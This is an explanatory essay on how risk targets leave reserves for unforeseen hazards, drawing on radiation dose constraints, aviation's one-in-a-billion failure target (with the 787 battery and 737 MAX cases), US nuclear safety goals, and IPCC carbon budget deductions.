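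In a 2000 IAEA Bulletin article about new sites for radioactive waste, Roger Clarke, then ICRP's chairman, gave the recommended maximum constraint as 0.3 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. ICRP repeated the figure in later guidance on waste disposal. In the UK, Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009) advised the same maximum for proposed sources in general in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*. ICRP's general range for public constraints is wider, at 1 mSv or less, although ICRP adds that a constraint will always be below the limit.

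A source that reaches the cap uses 30% of the limit and leaves 70%. The reserve that remains depends on how many sources expose the same people. Two sources at the cap leave 40%, three leave 10%, and a fourth would exceed the limit. A cap on each source therefore guarantees a reserve only if something also restricts the number of sources.

ICRP considered the objection that separate caps might not protect people who live near several sources, and answered that one source will generally dominate. It also acknowledged that regulators can rarely assess a person's total exposure. The gap between 0.3 and 1 therefore makes room mainly for other regulated sources that nobody has added up. ICRP does not justify the gap as a reserve for growth or for unforeseen kinds of source, although it could absorb either.

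A single dominant source is plausible for a village next to one power station, but less so for a coast with several plants or lingering older releases. Cooper and colleagues recommended counting past planned releases against the limit because long-lived radioactive material can build up in the environment. Part of the 70% may therefore be used up before a new plant opens. The same difficulty in adding up doses makes it hard to check whether the remaining margin has been enough.

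Cooper and colleagues also advised the government to choose a constraint below 0.15 mSv for new nuclear power stations and waste facilities. Designers can reduce exposures more easily before a plant is built. Scientists might also revise their estimates of radiation's harm while a plant was being planned and built, for example as more data came in on diseases other than cancer. If the estimated harm per millisievert doubled, a plant designed for 0.15 mSv would carry the risk that regulators had previously associated with 0.3 mSv. The lower constraint is an uncertainty margin that protects people from errors in the estimated harm of radiation, which would affect every source at once.

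Regulators do not enforce constraints as strictly as limits. If an operating plant exceeds its constraint, ICRP wants someone to investigate, but Cooper and colleagues agreed that this alone need not lead to regulatory action. There has also been pressure to loosen the figure. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that ICRP was moving towards a constraint of 1 mSv, which would have let a single source use the whole limit. It expected the change to have little effect on exposure from the nuclear industry's operations, but to make closed sites cheaper to clean up.

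### The case for a combined reserve

A single reserve is simpler because planners have only one number to calculate and defend, and they do not have to guess whether the next decade will bring new factories or newly discovered sources.

Pooling can also reduce the total reserve needed, because bad cases of growth and model error seldom occur together. Suppose that in a bad case growth exceeds its forecast by 60 kg, and that in an equally bad case the model is wrong by 80 kg. Separate reserves would need to total 140 kg. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, a single reserve of 100 kg has the same chance of covering their sum as each separate reserve has of covering its own error, because √(60² + 80²) = 100.

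The calculation for a shared reserve assumes that growth differs from its forecast only by chance. Insurers can make a similar assumption because the number of fires their customers have doesn't depend on how much money is left in the fund. But a state can keep approving new dischargers until the margin is gone, and the calculation fails if officials treat unused margin as a reason to do so. Pooling would therefore require a firm ceiling on growth, which is most of what a separate growth allowance provides.

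Separate reserves can also be adjusted. Oregon's environment department can revise a limit and its allocations to accommodate changed needs if it gives public notice. Wisconsin's 1981 rules required a review at least every five years. At a review, officials can openly propose moving part of the margin to growth, and other people can ask what protection would remain.

If the state in the example can't hold back more than 10%, it could still label 60 kg of the reserve as growth and 40 kg as protection against error. The labels wouldn't make the lake any safer once growth had used its share, but they would make clear that the margin for error is 4%, not 10%.

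If there were more room, the state could keep 60 kg for growth and 100 kg for error and surprises, and allow transfers only from the first reserve to the second. An unlisted source that turned up early could then use up to 160 kg, while new dischargers could use only the 60 kg. Once that was gone, the next factory would have to wait until an existing source cut its phosphorus, and the 100 kg would remain available for error and surprises.

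## Aviation's assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions

A failure condition is the effect on an aircraft of one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. Regulators call it catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, which usually means losing the aircraft. For airliners, they want each catastrophic condition to have an average probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They reached that figure by assuming, without a count, that there were one hundred such conditions and dividing a total risk target equally among them.

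### Where one in a billion comes from

The derivation is in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. The FAA traces the number to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. Their reasoning had three steps:

1. They put the probability of a severe accident from any cause at about 1 per million flight hours.
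2. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. This gave a target for systems of 1 per 10 million hours.
3. To check that target, they would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which they found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share.

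10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the British numbers in 1982. European regulators give the same derivation in *AMJ25.1309 Change15* and say they assumed the hundred failure conditions "arbitrarily".

Accounts of the starting figure differ. According to the *Vertical* magazine article *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Systems would have caused about a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, and regulators set a target of one per 10 million hours to improve on that. The stricter target did not create a reserve, because regulators divided all of it among the assumed failure conditions.

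### Whether the hundred contains a reserve

The FAA describes no reserve for unforeseen failures within the assumed hundred. The nearest thing to a defence of the number is a passage in *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. Peter Ladkin (2024) quoted it to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*. Lloyd and Tye suppose that as many as 100 catastrophic effects have "emerged from the safety assessment", so all hundred are conditions the analysts have found.

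They then check whether the total is tolerable. One hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would suffer one of these events in about 33 years, which they consider close to "virtually never". Fleets are now too large for that argument. Ladkin gives the number of Boeing 787s in service as 1,115, and with the same usage and total risk, they would suffer one about every three years.

A reserve can still arise unintentionally if an aircraft has fewer than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions. No published count appears to exist for a modern airliner, so the 40 and 300 in this table are illustrations. The risk figures are in events per billion flight hours, and the target for all systems together is 100.

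| Catastrophic conditions | Total if each is at its limit of 1 | Left for anything else | Total if each is at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 300 | 300 | None (200 over) | 900 |

With 40 conditions, 60% of the target is unused, which would cover an unknown-to-known ratio of 1.5. With 300, the listed conditions alone use three times the target. The last column reflects a tolerance in the circular, under which the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. If every condition were at three times the limit, 34 would exceed the target. Conditions with probabilities well below their limits would lower the total.

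No rule reserves the unused shares, so if a designer adds a system with its own catastrophic failure condition, the new condition gets the same limit of one in a billion, and the manufacturer need not show that the total is still within the target. The FAA introduced its numbers mainly to stop the spread of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit for each condition cannot do this alone, because the total allowed risk rises with the number of conditions.

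The total risk target started from an estimate of the actual crash rate, which includes crashes that nobody foresaw. Regulators divided the whole target among the conditions that an analysis would list, leaving no formal allowance for unforeseen ones.

The FAA would object to treating the figure as a budget. It says its numbers "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are for hazards that can be controlled statistically, and manufacturers must use them together with engineering judgement. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft built under the whole set of rules have been acceptably safe in service. That record supports the rules as a whole, but it cannot show whether one hundred was a good guess.

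### What protects against unlisted failures

Much of the protection comes from fail-safe design. Engineers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. A valve whose failure would bring down the aircraft is normally unacceptable, even if its maker calculates a failure rate of one in 100 billion hours. The FAA makes an exception only where any experienced person would agree that the failure would not happen, and it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for one. The FAA wrote in the previous version of the circular, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), that a service record free of the failure "can never be enough".

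The ban works without a complete list of causes. A second hydraulic system installed in case the first one leaks also helps if the first fails because of a manufacturing fault that nobody had considered, unless both systems have the same fault. The FAA therefore treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also expects analysts to search for shared causes, for example by checking each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. Nuclear regulators call their version of this layered protection "defence in depth".

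The FAA circular also lists margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions" as a fail-safe technique. These margins serve the same purpose as a reserve, but engineers build them in as extra strength or capacity, not as unallocated probability. The circular gives no size for them.

Design errors need different treatment because they have no failure rate. Unlike wear in a pump, a software mistake is present from the start and takes effect whenever certain inputs occur. In 1988 the FAA considered it infeasible to assess how many software errors, or what kinds, might remain after testing. Manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, a planned series of checks that the requirements are complete and correct and that the finished system meets them. The checks are more rigorous for systems whose malfunction would have worse effects. Development assurance reduces errors without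 estimating how many are left, so nobody can convert it into a reserve share.

When there is too little data on a new technology to validate an important assumption, the FAA asks for either extra conservatism or proof that the conclusions do not depend on that assumption. The manufacturer can relax the extra conservatism as more is learned from the aircraft's time in service, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks. The hundred shares, however, stay the same size for old and new technology.

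### The Boeing 787's batteries

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the FAA ordered US operators to stop flying 787s until they had modified the battery system.

Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this on about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design, none of which had failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found no analysis of whether those cells had worked in similar conditions. By the day of the Takamatsu event, the 787 fleet had had two events in 51,662 flight hours. That is nearly 400 times the predicted rate, although stopping the count at the second event exaggerates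 the ratio. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) covers a longer period, with three events in fewer than 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

Boeing had listed a battery fire as catastrophic, but the hazard was underestimated. The FAA had noted in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were especially prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably. Boeing knew that a short circuit inside a cell could make it vent, but believed that only overcharging could start a fire, and it required that overcharging be a one-in-a-billion event.

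Boeing relied largely on one documented test to rule out a fire from a short circuit. In 2006 the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through a cell, and the neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. The test used a preproduction battery, below its maximum operating temperature and without the ground wire it would have in the aircraft. When Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries, the failure spread in the two that they had grounded as in the aircraft. Boeing had other warnings during development, including a laboratory fire in 2006 and a cell that vented in a 2009 test. These led to changes in the battery, but Boeing's safety assessment still assumed that a short circuit would affect only one cell. A comment in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan* points out that the analysis of failure modes and effects did not adequately account for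 the effects.

Even a generous reserve would have been too small. If catastrophic failures across all systems had occurred at the target rate of 1 per 10 million hours, the chance of at least one in 51,662 hours would have been about 0.5%. The Boston fire is an imperfect comparison because it started after the passengers had left, but Boeing had classified battery fires as catastrophic.

The ban on catastrophic single failures did not help either. A short circuit in one cell is a single failure, but Boeing's analysts did not think it could be catastrophic, so they had no reason to apply the ban.

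Boeing's redesign depended less on knowing the cause, which the NTSB never established. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. In January 2014, a cell overheated in one of the redesigned batteries, and the enclosure contained the fluid that escaped, although engineers had still not explained the fault. A fire in the whole battery would have been a harder test.

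### The 737 MAX accidents

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Boeing also underestimated this hazard. It had considered an unintended activation of MCAS, but classified the effect in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. American accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure, which in the accidents also set off several other warnings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manuals, so for them the hazard was unlisted.

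The classification determined which protections applied. A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not cover it. Tightening the catastrophic limit tenfold, to keep 90% of the target in reserve, would not have changed the requirement for MCAS. Development assurance could not make up for the error while engineers were checking the software against a mistaken assumption about pilots.

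The FAA still does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. An analyst may assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and pilots fail to deal with it one time in 100, the result is one accident per 10 million hours, the entire target for aircraft systems.

After the accidents, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. In the 2024 circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to consult pilots and human factors specialists and to consider what happens if the crew responds late or wrongly. If the crew cannot reliably do what the analysis assumes, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

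### The 2024 rule

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* rule, which took effect in September 2024, deals mainly with failures that stay hidden. For example, a backup valve may jam without warning and stay jammed until the next inspection, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules allowed it to certify such a design.

Designers must now eliminate these hidden failures where practical. When a catastrophe would take two failures, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the rule also limits both the probability of the hidden failure and the failure rate of the remaining component. In one of the FAA's examples, the hidden failure is present 1 time in 1,000 and the remaining component fails once in a million hours, so the combined probability is one in a billion per hour. A hidden failure with a probability of 1 in a million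 and a component that fails once in 1,000 hours would give the same result, but the component is too unreliable to pass. If the estimate for the hidden failure were far too low, passengers on the second design would depend on that component.

The rule also applies more consistent criteria across the aircraft's systems, so a hazard is less likely to fall between requirements. With the accompanying circular, the FAA responded to an NTSB recommendation, made after the Boston fire, that manufacturers should identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The circular is not binding, and manufacturers may propose other ways to comply. The FAA kept the one-in-a-billion figure, and manufacturers can still meet it one condition at a time, without counting the conditions.

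## US nuclear safety goals and the health objectives behind them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a total risk target for people who live near a reactor, and simpler goals that its staff use in daily work. The simpler goals are stricter than the target requires, and the gap could serve as a reserve.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, two inquiries told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it thought reactors should be. The agency's commissioners settled on two "health objectives" in 1986, and the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) gives the history of these objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer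 from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commissioners considered 0.1% low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry about the plant.

To check a plant against these objectives, an analyst has to estimate how often each accident would happen, how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would kill. Each step adds work and uncertainty. NRC staff therefore usually stop before estimating deaths and use two working goals. Core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

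### The calculation that links them

An appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) shows that a plant which meets the working goals will generally meet the health objectives. It uses one multiplication:

Resident's yearly risk = frequency of the accident × chance that the accident kills the resident

The chances of death come from a 1990 risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia. In the worst case, a large early release gave someone within a mile a 3% chance of prompt death, and core damage gave someone within 10 miles a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer.

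| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from all other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health objective (0.1% of that) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Working goal | 1 large early release in 100,000 years | 1 core damage accident in 10,000 years |
| Chance that the accident kills the resident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resident's risk if the plant just meets the goal | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
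| Spare factor | 1.7 | 5 |
| Share of the objective left over | 40% | 80% |

The NRC rounds the spare factor for prompt death to "about two". If each gap were entirely a reserve for unknown hazards, it would cover unknown risk up to 0.67 times the known risk for prompt death and 4 times for cancer. Benjamin and colleagues give 4 as the typical ratio for a complex system with little operating experience, so the cancer gap would be just large enough for such a system and the prompt-death gap would be much too small.

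The chances of death include a further implicit margin because the staff assumed that the containment, the building meant to hold radioactive material in, was wide open. White (2024) re-examined the Surry results in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* and found that the release behind the 3% figure accounted for only 8% of the plant's prompt-death risk, and the release behind the 0.4% figure for about 0.2% of its cancer risk.

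Newer studies of severe accidents suggest a far larger gap. *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from EPRI, a research institute funded by the power industry, puts the margin at a factor of more than 20,000 for prompt death and between about 70 and 300 for cancer. The prompt-death figure is so high because a release large enough to kill and fast enough to reach people before they evacuate now seems extremely unlikely. EPRI cautions that these results are for particular plants and accidents.

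The objectives would also change if the NRC updated the death rates they are based on. According to White, by 2022 the accidental death rate had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses, while the cancer death rate had fallen to 1.4 in 1,000. With those rates, the spare factors would be 2.3 and 3.5 respectively. White doubts that overdoses should be counted, since the objective refers to accidents to which the population is "generally exposed".

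### The abandoned one-in-a-million goal

The 1986 policy also proposed that the staff examine a much stricter goal of less than one large release of any kind per million reactor-years. The commissioners did not define "large". In 1990 they acknowledged that the goal was stricter than the health objectives, but thought the difference was within a factor of ten.

The staff tried to define a large release as one that could kill at least one person outside the plant. According to the NRC's history, they concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the goal several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. For example, suppose that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and that a release is just large enough to kill one of them. The average resident then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the accident. If such releases happen once in a million years, the average risk is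 1 in a billion a year, which is 500 times lower than the objective. If the chance of dying were instead 3%, the figure from the Surry study, the risk would be only 17 times lower.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the commissioners, supported dropping the effort. A large-release goal would either replace the health objectives or, if the staff made it consistent with them, add nothing. The commissioners agreed in June 1993. In 1997, when the staff proposed the present goal for large early releases, they described 1 in 100,000 as the value needed to meet the prompt-death objective "without undue conservatism".

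### Whether the gap was deliberate

EPRI says the working goals were derived to leave some margin. In White's version of the calculation, dividing the prompt-death objective by 3% gives a limit of 1.67 large early releases per 100,000 years, which the NRC rounded down to 1. Dividing the cancer objective by 0.4% gives 5 core damage accidents per 10,000 years, which the NRC also rounded down to 1. The margins, factors of 1.7 and 5, therefore come entirely from rounding down to a power of ten.

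The core damage goal predates the calculation that showed it was strict enough. The advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1980, ten years before the Surry figures were published. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed the same number in 1981. The Forum reasoned that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once every several decades across all the reactors it expected to be running. A goal of 1 in 5,000 would also have passed the later test.

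The advisory committee also had a rule against large hidden margins. Each simpler goal had to be consistent with the one above it and not so strict that it amounted to a new policy. The commissioners told their staff to follow this rule. The committee worried about "inevitable incompleteness" in risk analysis, but in 1987 it asked the staff to allow for it with margins in the regulations. It had earlier backed the principle that no single issue should use more than about 10% of an objective. Like the cap on each source of radiation, this limit creates no reserve by itself, because ten such issues could use the whole objective.

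The gap is best understood as a by-product of rounding and cautious assumptions. Officials were content to keep this small gap, but they treated the much larger one they found in the one-in-a-million goal as a defect.

### What can use up the gap

The Surry figures cover only accidents that start inside the plant. If a plant's analysis leaves out earthquakes, the plant's total risk is higher than the analysis shows. An earthquake could also block roads, so a release could reach people who would normally have had time to leave. EPRI's very large margin for prompt death relies on evacuation, so it would shrink in that case.

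Several reactors on one site can also use up the gap between the goals and the health objectives, because the NRC's calculation applies the objectives to each reactor separately. A person who lives beside two reactors that just meet the goal for large early releases has a risk of 6 in 10 million, which is above the objective. For cancer, five reactors would reach the objective. Real plants often do better than the goals, but the goals alone do not keep the risk to neighbours of a large site within the objectives.

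In 1983 the commissioners left sabotage out of the safety goals because they had no basis for measuring the risk, and said they would do everything necessary to keep it very low. Poor management is only partly covered. The advisory committee pointed out in 1987 that the available methods mostly analysed a plant's design and did little to assess how well people ran it.

Unlisted accidents have to fit into whatever remains of the risk target, and that remainder protects only against deaths, the only harm the target covers. An accident can kill almost nobody and still make a region uninhabitable. NRC staff considered a goal for contaminated land in 2000 but advised against it because the consequences were too hard to predict. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, they offered the commissioners the option of exploring a policy on property damage, but in 2013 the commissioners chose to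 update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

### Defence in depth

The NRC relies mainly on defence in depth to protect against accidents that the analysis cannot count. Its 2007 study defines defence in depth as a way to address uncertainty with "successive measures" that prevent an accident or limit the damage. Engineers try to keep the fuel from overheating, but they also build a containment in case it does. Regulators favour sites with few people nearby and require emergency plans in case the containment fails.

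The advisory committee explained this approach in 1980. It thought that nobody could show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than once in 10,000 years, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events might cause several failures at once. It therefore wanted separate limits on core melts and on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. In 1987 it recommended that this chance be less than 1 in 10, and the commissioners later accepted that figure for new versions of existing reactor designs.

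Suppose an unlisted hazard adds one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. If the containment holds nine times out of ten, the hazard adds only one large release per 100,000 reactor-years. But if the same hazard also breaks the containment, every one of these accidents becomes a large release. Core damage and containment failure therefore need to have different causes, which is difficult to check for a hazard nobody has thought of.

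Extra layers also don't show how much risk remains, so they cannot be converted directly into a reserve share. They are still useful when the calculated risk looks low. EPRI doubts that the frequency of large early releases is a very meaningful measure any more, but it wants plants to maintain their containments for defence in depth.

The NRC can also demand more than its existing rules require if new information reveals "an unforeseen hazard" or shows that a known one is substantially more likely than previously thought, as the commissioners confirmed in 1997. It can use this power only after someone has noticed the hazard, perhaps because of an accident.

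### Three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years

The Reactor Safety Study predicted in 1975 that a US reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years. Benjamin and colleagues, who also use spaceflight data, compared this prediction with the record of the world's commercial reactors. By the end of 2012 those reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

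Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, a factor missing from the study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that analysts did not then model. Benjamin and colleagues concede that Fukushima might count as an underestimated risk too, but a single accident of that type could also have been bad luck.

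If the true rate was four times the predicted one, the unknown-to-known ratio was 3 and the reserve share should have been 75%. A plant would then need a calculated core damage frequency below 1 in 40,000 to meet the goal of 1 in 10,000. The result changes a great deal with the period:

| Period | Accidents | Reactor-years | Actual rate ÷ predicted rate | Reserve share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
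| Up to Chernobyl | 2 | About 4,000 | 10 | 90% |
| After Chernobyl, to 2012 | 1 | About 11,080 | 1.8 | 45% |
| Whole period | 3 | 15,080 | 4 | 75% |

The ratio in the first row is inflated because the count stops soon after an accident. The lower ratio in the second row could mean that the industry learned from the first two accidents, but one accident is too few to show this. Even for the whole period, a 90% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 10. If the prediction had been exactly right, there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents.

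The NRC has objected to comparisons of this kind. After Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments gave much lower accident rates than the worldwide record, and that they had failed to predict the accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) is the agency's answer. It began as a project of George Apostolakis, then a commissioner, who was concerned that the first complaint rested on an "oversimplified analysis" and the second on a misunderstanding of what the models are for.

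The first objection has some force, because the Reactor Safety Study was about US plants and only one of the three accidents happened in the US. A world average combines different designs, operators and regulators, and may be a poor guide to any one plant. The ratio also depends on how accidents are counted. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event, but they note that it involved three melts. Counting each melt would raise the ratio from 4 to 6.6. The comparison is good evidence that the early analysis missed important causes, but it gives little support for any particular reserve.

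The record is also consistent with the core damage goal, though only narrowly. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is twice the rate the goal allows, but if every reactor in the world had exactly met the goal, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would have been 19%. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, the NRC's calculation would give a cancer risk of 8 in 10 million, which is 40% of the health objective. The gap left by rounding would therefore have been large enough to cover a core damage rate twice the goal.

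### Where the goals stand

The NRC's safety goals have never been licensing requirements. In 2001 the commissioners declined to add the working goals to the 1986 policy, and according to the NRC's history, the policy has not changed since it was issued. The agency completed that history in June 2025, so it does not cover any changes that later reforms may have made to the goals.

The status of the health objectives came up again when the NRC began writing Part 53, a set of licensing rules meant for any type of reactor. In 2023 the staff proposed requiring applicants to show that they met the health objectives, which would have made the objectives binding for the first time. The commissioners rejected the proposal. According to White, the proposed rule instead lets each applicant develop and justify an overall measure of risk, which could be the health objectives, core damage frequency or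 something new. An applicant's choice of measure could therefore determine whether its plant has any gap.

The gap can already disappear for some new designs. In 2020 the NRC endorsed an optional method for reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water. Designers who use it compare the plant's total risk directly with the limits of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million, so there is no working goal in between whose rounding would leave 40% or 80% of the objective unused. They count the risk per plant rather than per reactor, which can deal with the problem of several reactors on one site. There may still be plenty of room below the limits, because estimated risks for new designs are often at least ten times lower than for existing plants, but those estimates have the least operating experience behind them.

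## Deductions from the remaining carbon budget

The gap in the US nuclear goals came from rounding, but climate scientists have twice deliberately deducted an amount from the remaining carbon budget for processes their models leave out. The second deduction was about a ninth of the first.

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a chosen limit. Warming rises almost linearly with the total CO2 ever emitted, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into a limit in tonnes. The limit in tonnes is a total risk target, and dividing it between countries is an allocation.

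### How scientists calculate it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, combines several separately estimated terms:

Remaining budget = (L − H − N − Z) ÷ k − F − E

- L is the temperature limit.
- H is the warming that people have already caused.
- N is the future warming from everything other than CO2, such as methane.
- Z is any warming still to come after CO2 emissions stop.
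- k is the warming per tonne of CO2.
- F is a deduction for Earth system feedbacks that the models leave out. A feedback is a change that warming sets off and that then adds to the warming or reduces it. For example, thawing permafrost (ground that has stayed frozen for years) releases carbon.
- E is the CO2 emitted since the middle of the period used to measure H.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, apply this method to a limit of 1.5 °C. They put past warming at 1.24 °C, other future warming at 0.10 °C, warming after emissions stop at zero, and warming per tonne at 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes:

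(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0) ÷ 0.00045 = 356 billion tonnes

They then subtract 213 billion tonnes of recent emissions and 7 billion for the feedbacks, which leaves 136 billion. Their published figure is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The small difference probably comes from rounding in the inputs.

The deduction of 7 billion tonnes is tiny compared with possible errors elsewhere. A change of 0.01 °C in the estimate of past warming moves the budget by 22 billion tonnes.

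### From a lump sum to a list

In its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the IPCC estimated a single reduction of 100 billion tonnes over this century to cover the missing feedbacks. Rogelj, who worked on the carbon budgets, explains in *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers* (2021) that this estimate was crude, so the report left it out of the central figures. Readers who wanted to allow for the feedbacks had to subtract the 100 billion tonnes themselves.

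The IPCC's next budget, published in 2021, was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. According to Rogelj, it was virtually the same as the 2018 budget after adjusting for emissions in between. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, the 2018 budget must have been about 580 billion from the start of 2018, so the blanket reduction was worth

100 ÷ 580 = 17%

For the 2021 report, the IPCC replaced the lump sum with an assessment of permafrost thaw and many other feedbacks. Together they came to 26 ± 97 billion tonnes per degree of further warming, and this time the deduction went inside the main estimates. The IPCC put warming in 2010–2019 at 1.07 °C, which left 0.43 °C before the limit:

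0.43 × 26 = 11 billion tonnes

11 ÷ (500 + 11) = 2%

| Estimate | Deduction (billion tonnes) | 1.5 °C budget before deduction | Share | In the headline figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2018 | 100 | 580 | 17% | No |
| IPCC, 2021 | 11 | 511 | 2% | Yes |
| Forster and colleagues, 2026 | 7 | 137 | 5% | Yes |

The itemised deduction shrinks as the world approaches the limit, because it depends on how much further warming the limit allows. If scientists still subtracted a fixed lump sum of 100 billion tonnes, it would take up 73% of the 2026 budget.

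### A deduction that could be negative

Over 0.43 °C, the ± 97 becomes ± 42 billion tonnes, so the 2021 range runs from a deduction of 53 billion tonnes to an addition of 31 billion. An addition is possible because some feedbacks may reduce warming.

This makes the term different from a reserve. The family renovating its house set money aside for surprises that would raise the cost, such as the old well. Similarly, an unlisted accident can only add to the risk of a reactor or an aircraft. The missing climate feedbacks, however, could make the budget smaller or larger, and 11 billion tonnes is the IPCC's central estimate of their net effect. Subtracting it corrects an expected error but provides no protection if the feedbacks turn out worse than expected, which is about as likely as not.

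The protection has to come from the ± 97. If that figure is one standard deviation of a bell curve, there is a 39% chance that the feedbacks on the list would enlarge the budget. A planner who wanted to be 95% sure of covering them would need to hold back

0.43 × (26 + 1.64 × 97) = 80 billion tonnes

That is 16% of the budget, or seven times the central estimate. On the same assumptions, the old lump sum of 100 billion tonnes would have had about a 98% chance of being enough, so it looks sensible as a cautious reserve, though too large as a best guess.

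Governments can also be cautious by choosing a budget with a better chance of success. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C and 30 billion for an 83% chance. The difference of 100 billion tonnes is a margin for uncertainty in the Earth's immediate response to CO2, which is the only uncertainty these likelihoods cover. Forster and colleagues report that when they account for other uncertainties, including the missing feedbacks, the budget for a high chance of meeting a low limit falls below zero.

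### Permafrost and wildfire

Critics quickly pointed out gaps in the 2021 list. Woodwell Climate, an American research centre, objected in its *Review of permafrost science in IPCC's AR6 WG1* that the IPCC had assumed permafrost emissions would rise in proportion to warming and had left abrupt thaw and the effects of fire out of its estimate.

In gradual thaw, the layer of soil that thaws each summer slowly gets deeper. Abrupt thaw happens where the ground contains a lot of ice. When the ice melts, the surface can collapse and quickly expose deep carbon, often in wet conditions that produce methane. Wildfires burn carbon in the soil itself and remove the surface layer that insulates the permafrost below.

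Even gradual thaw may matter more than the 2021 deduction suggests. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *How Permafrost Thaw Diminishes the Remaining Carbon Budget* describes a 2025 study led by Goran Georgievski. The researchers ran a full climate model to 2300, with and without permafrost carbon, and used an algorithm to calculate the emissions compatible with each temperature target. Including permafrost carbon cut the budget for 2 °C by 20% over this century, or by 13% over the period to 2300. For 3 °C, the cut by 2300 was 11%. The model did not include abrupt thaw.

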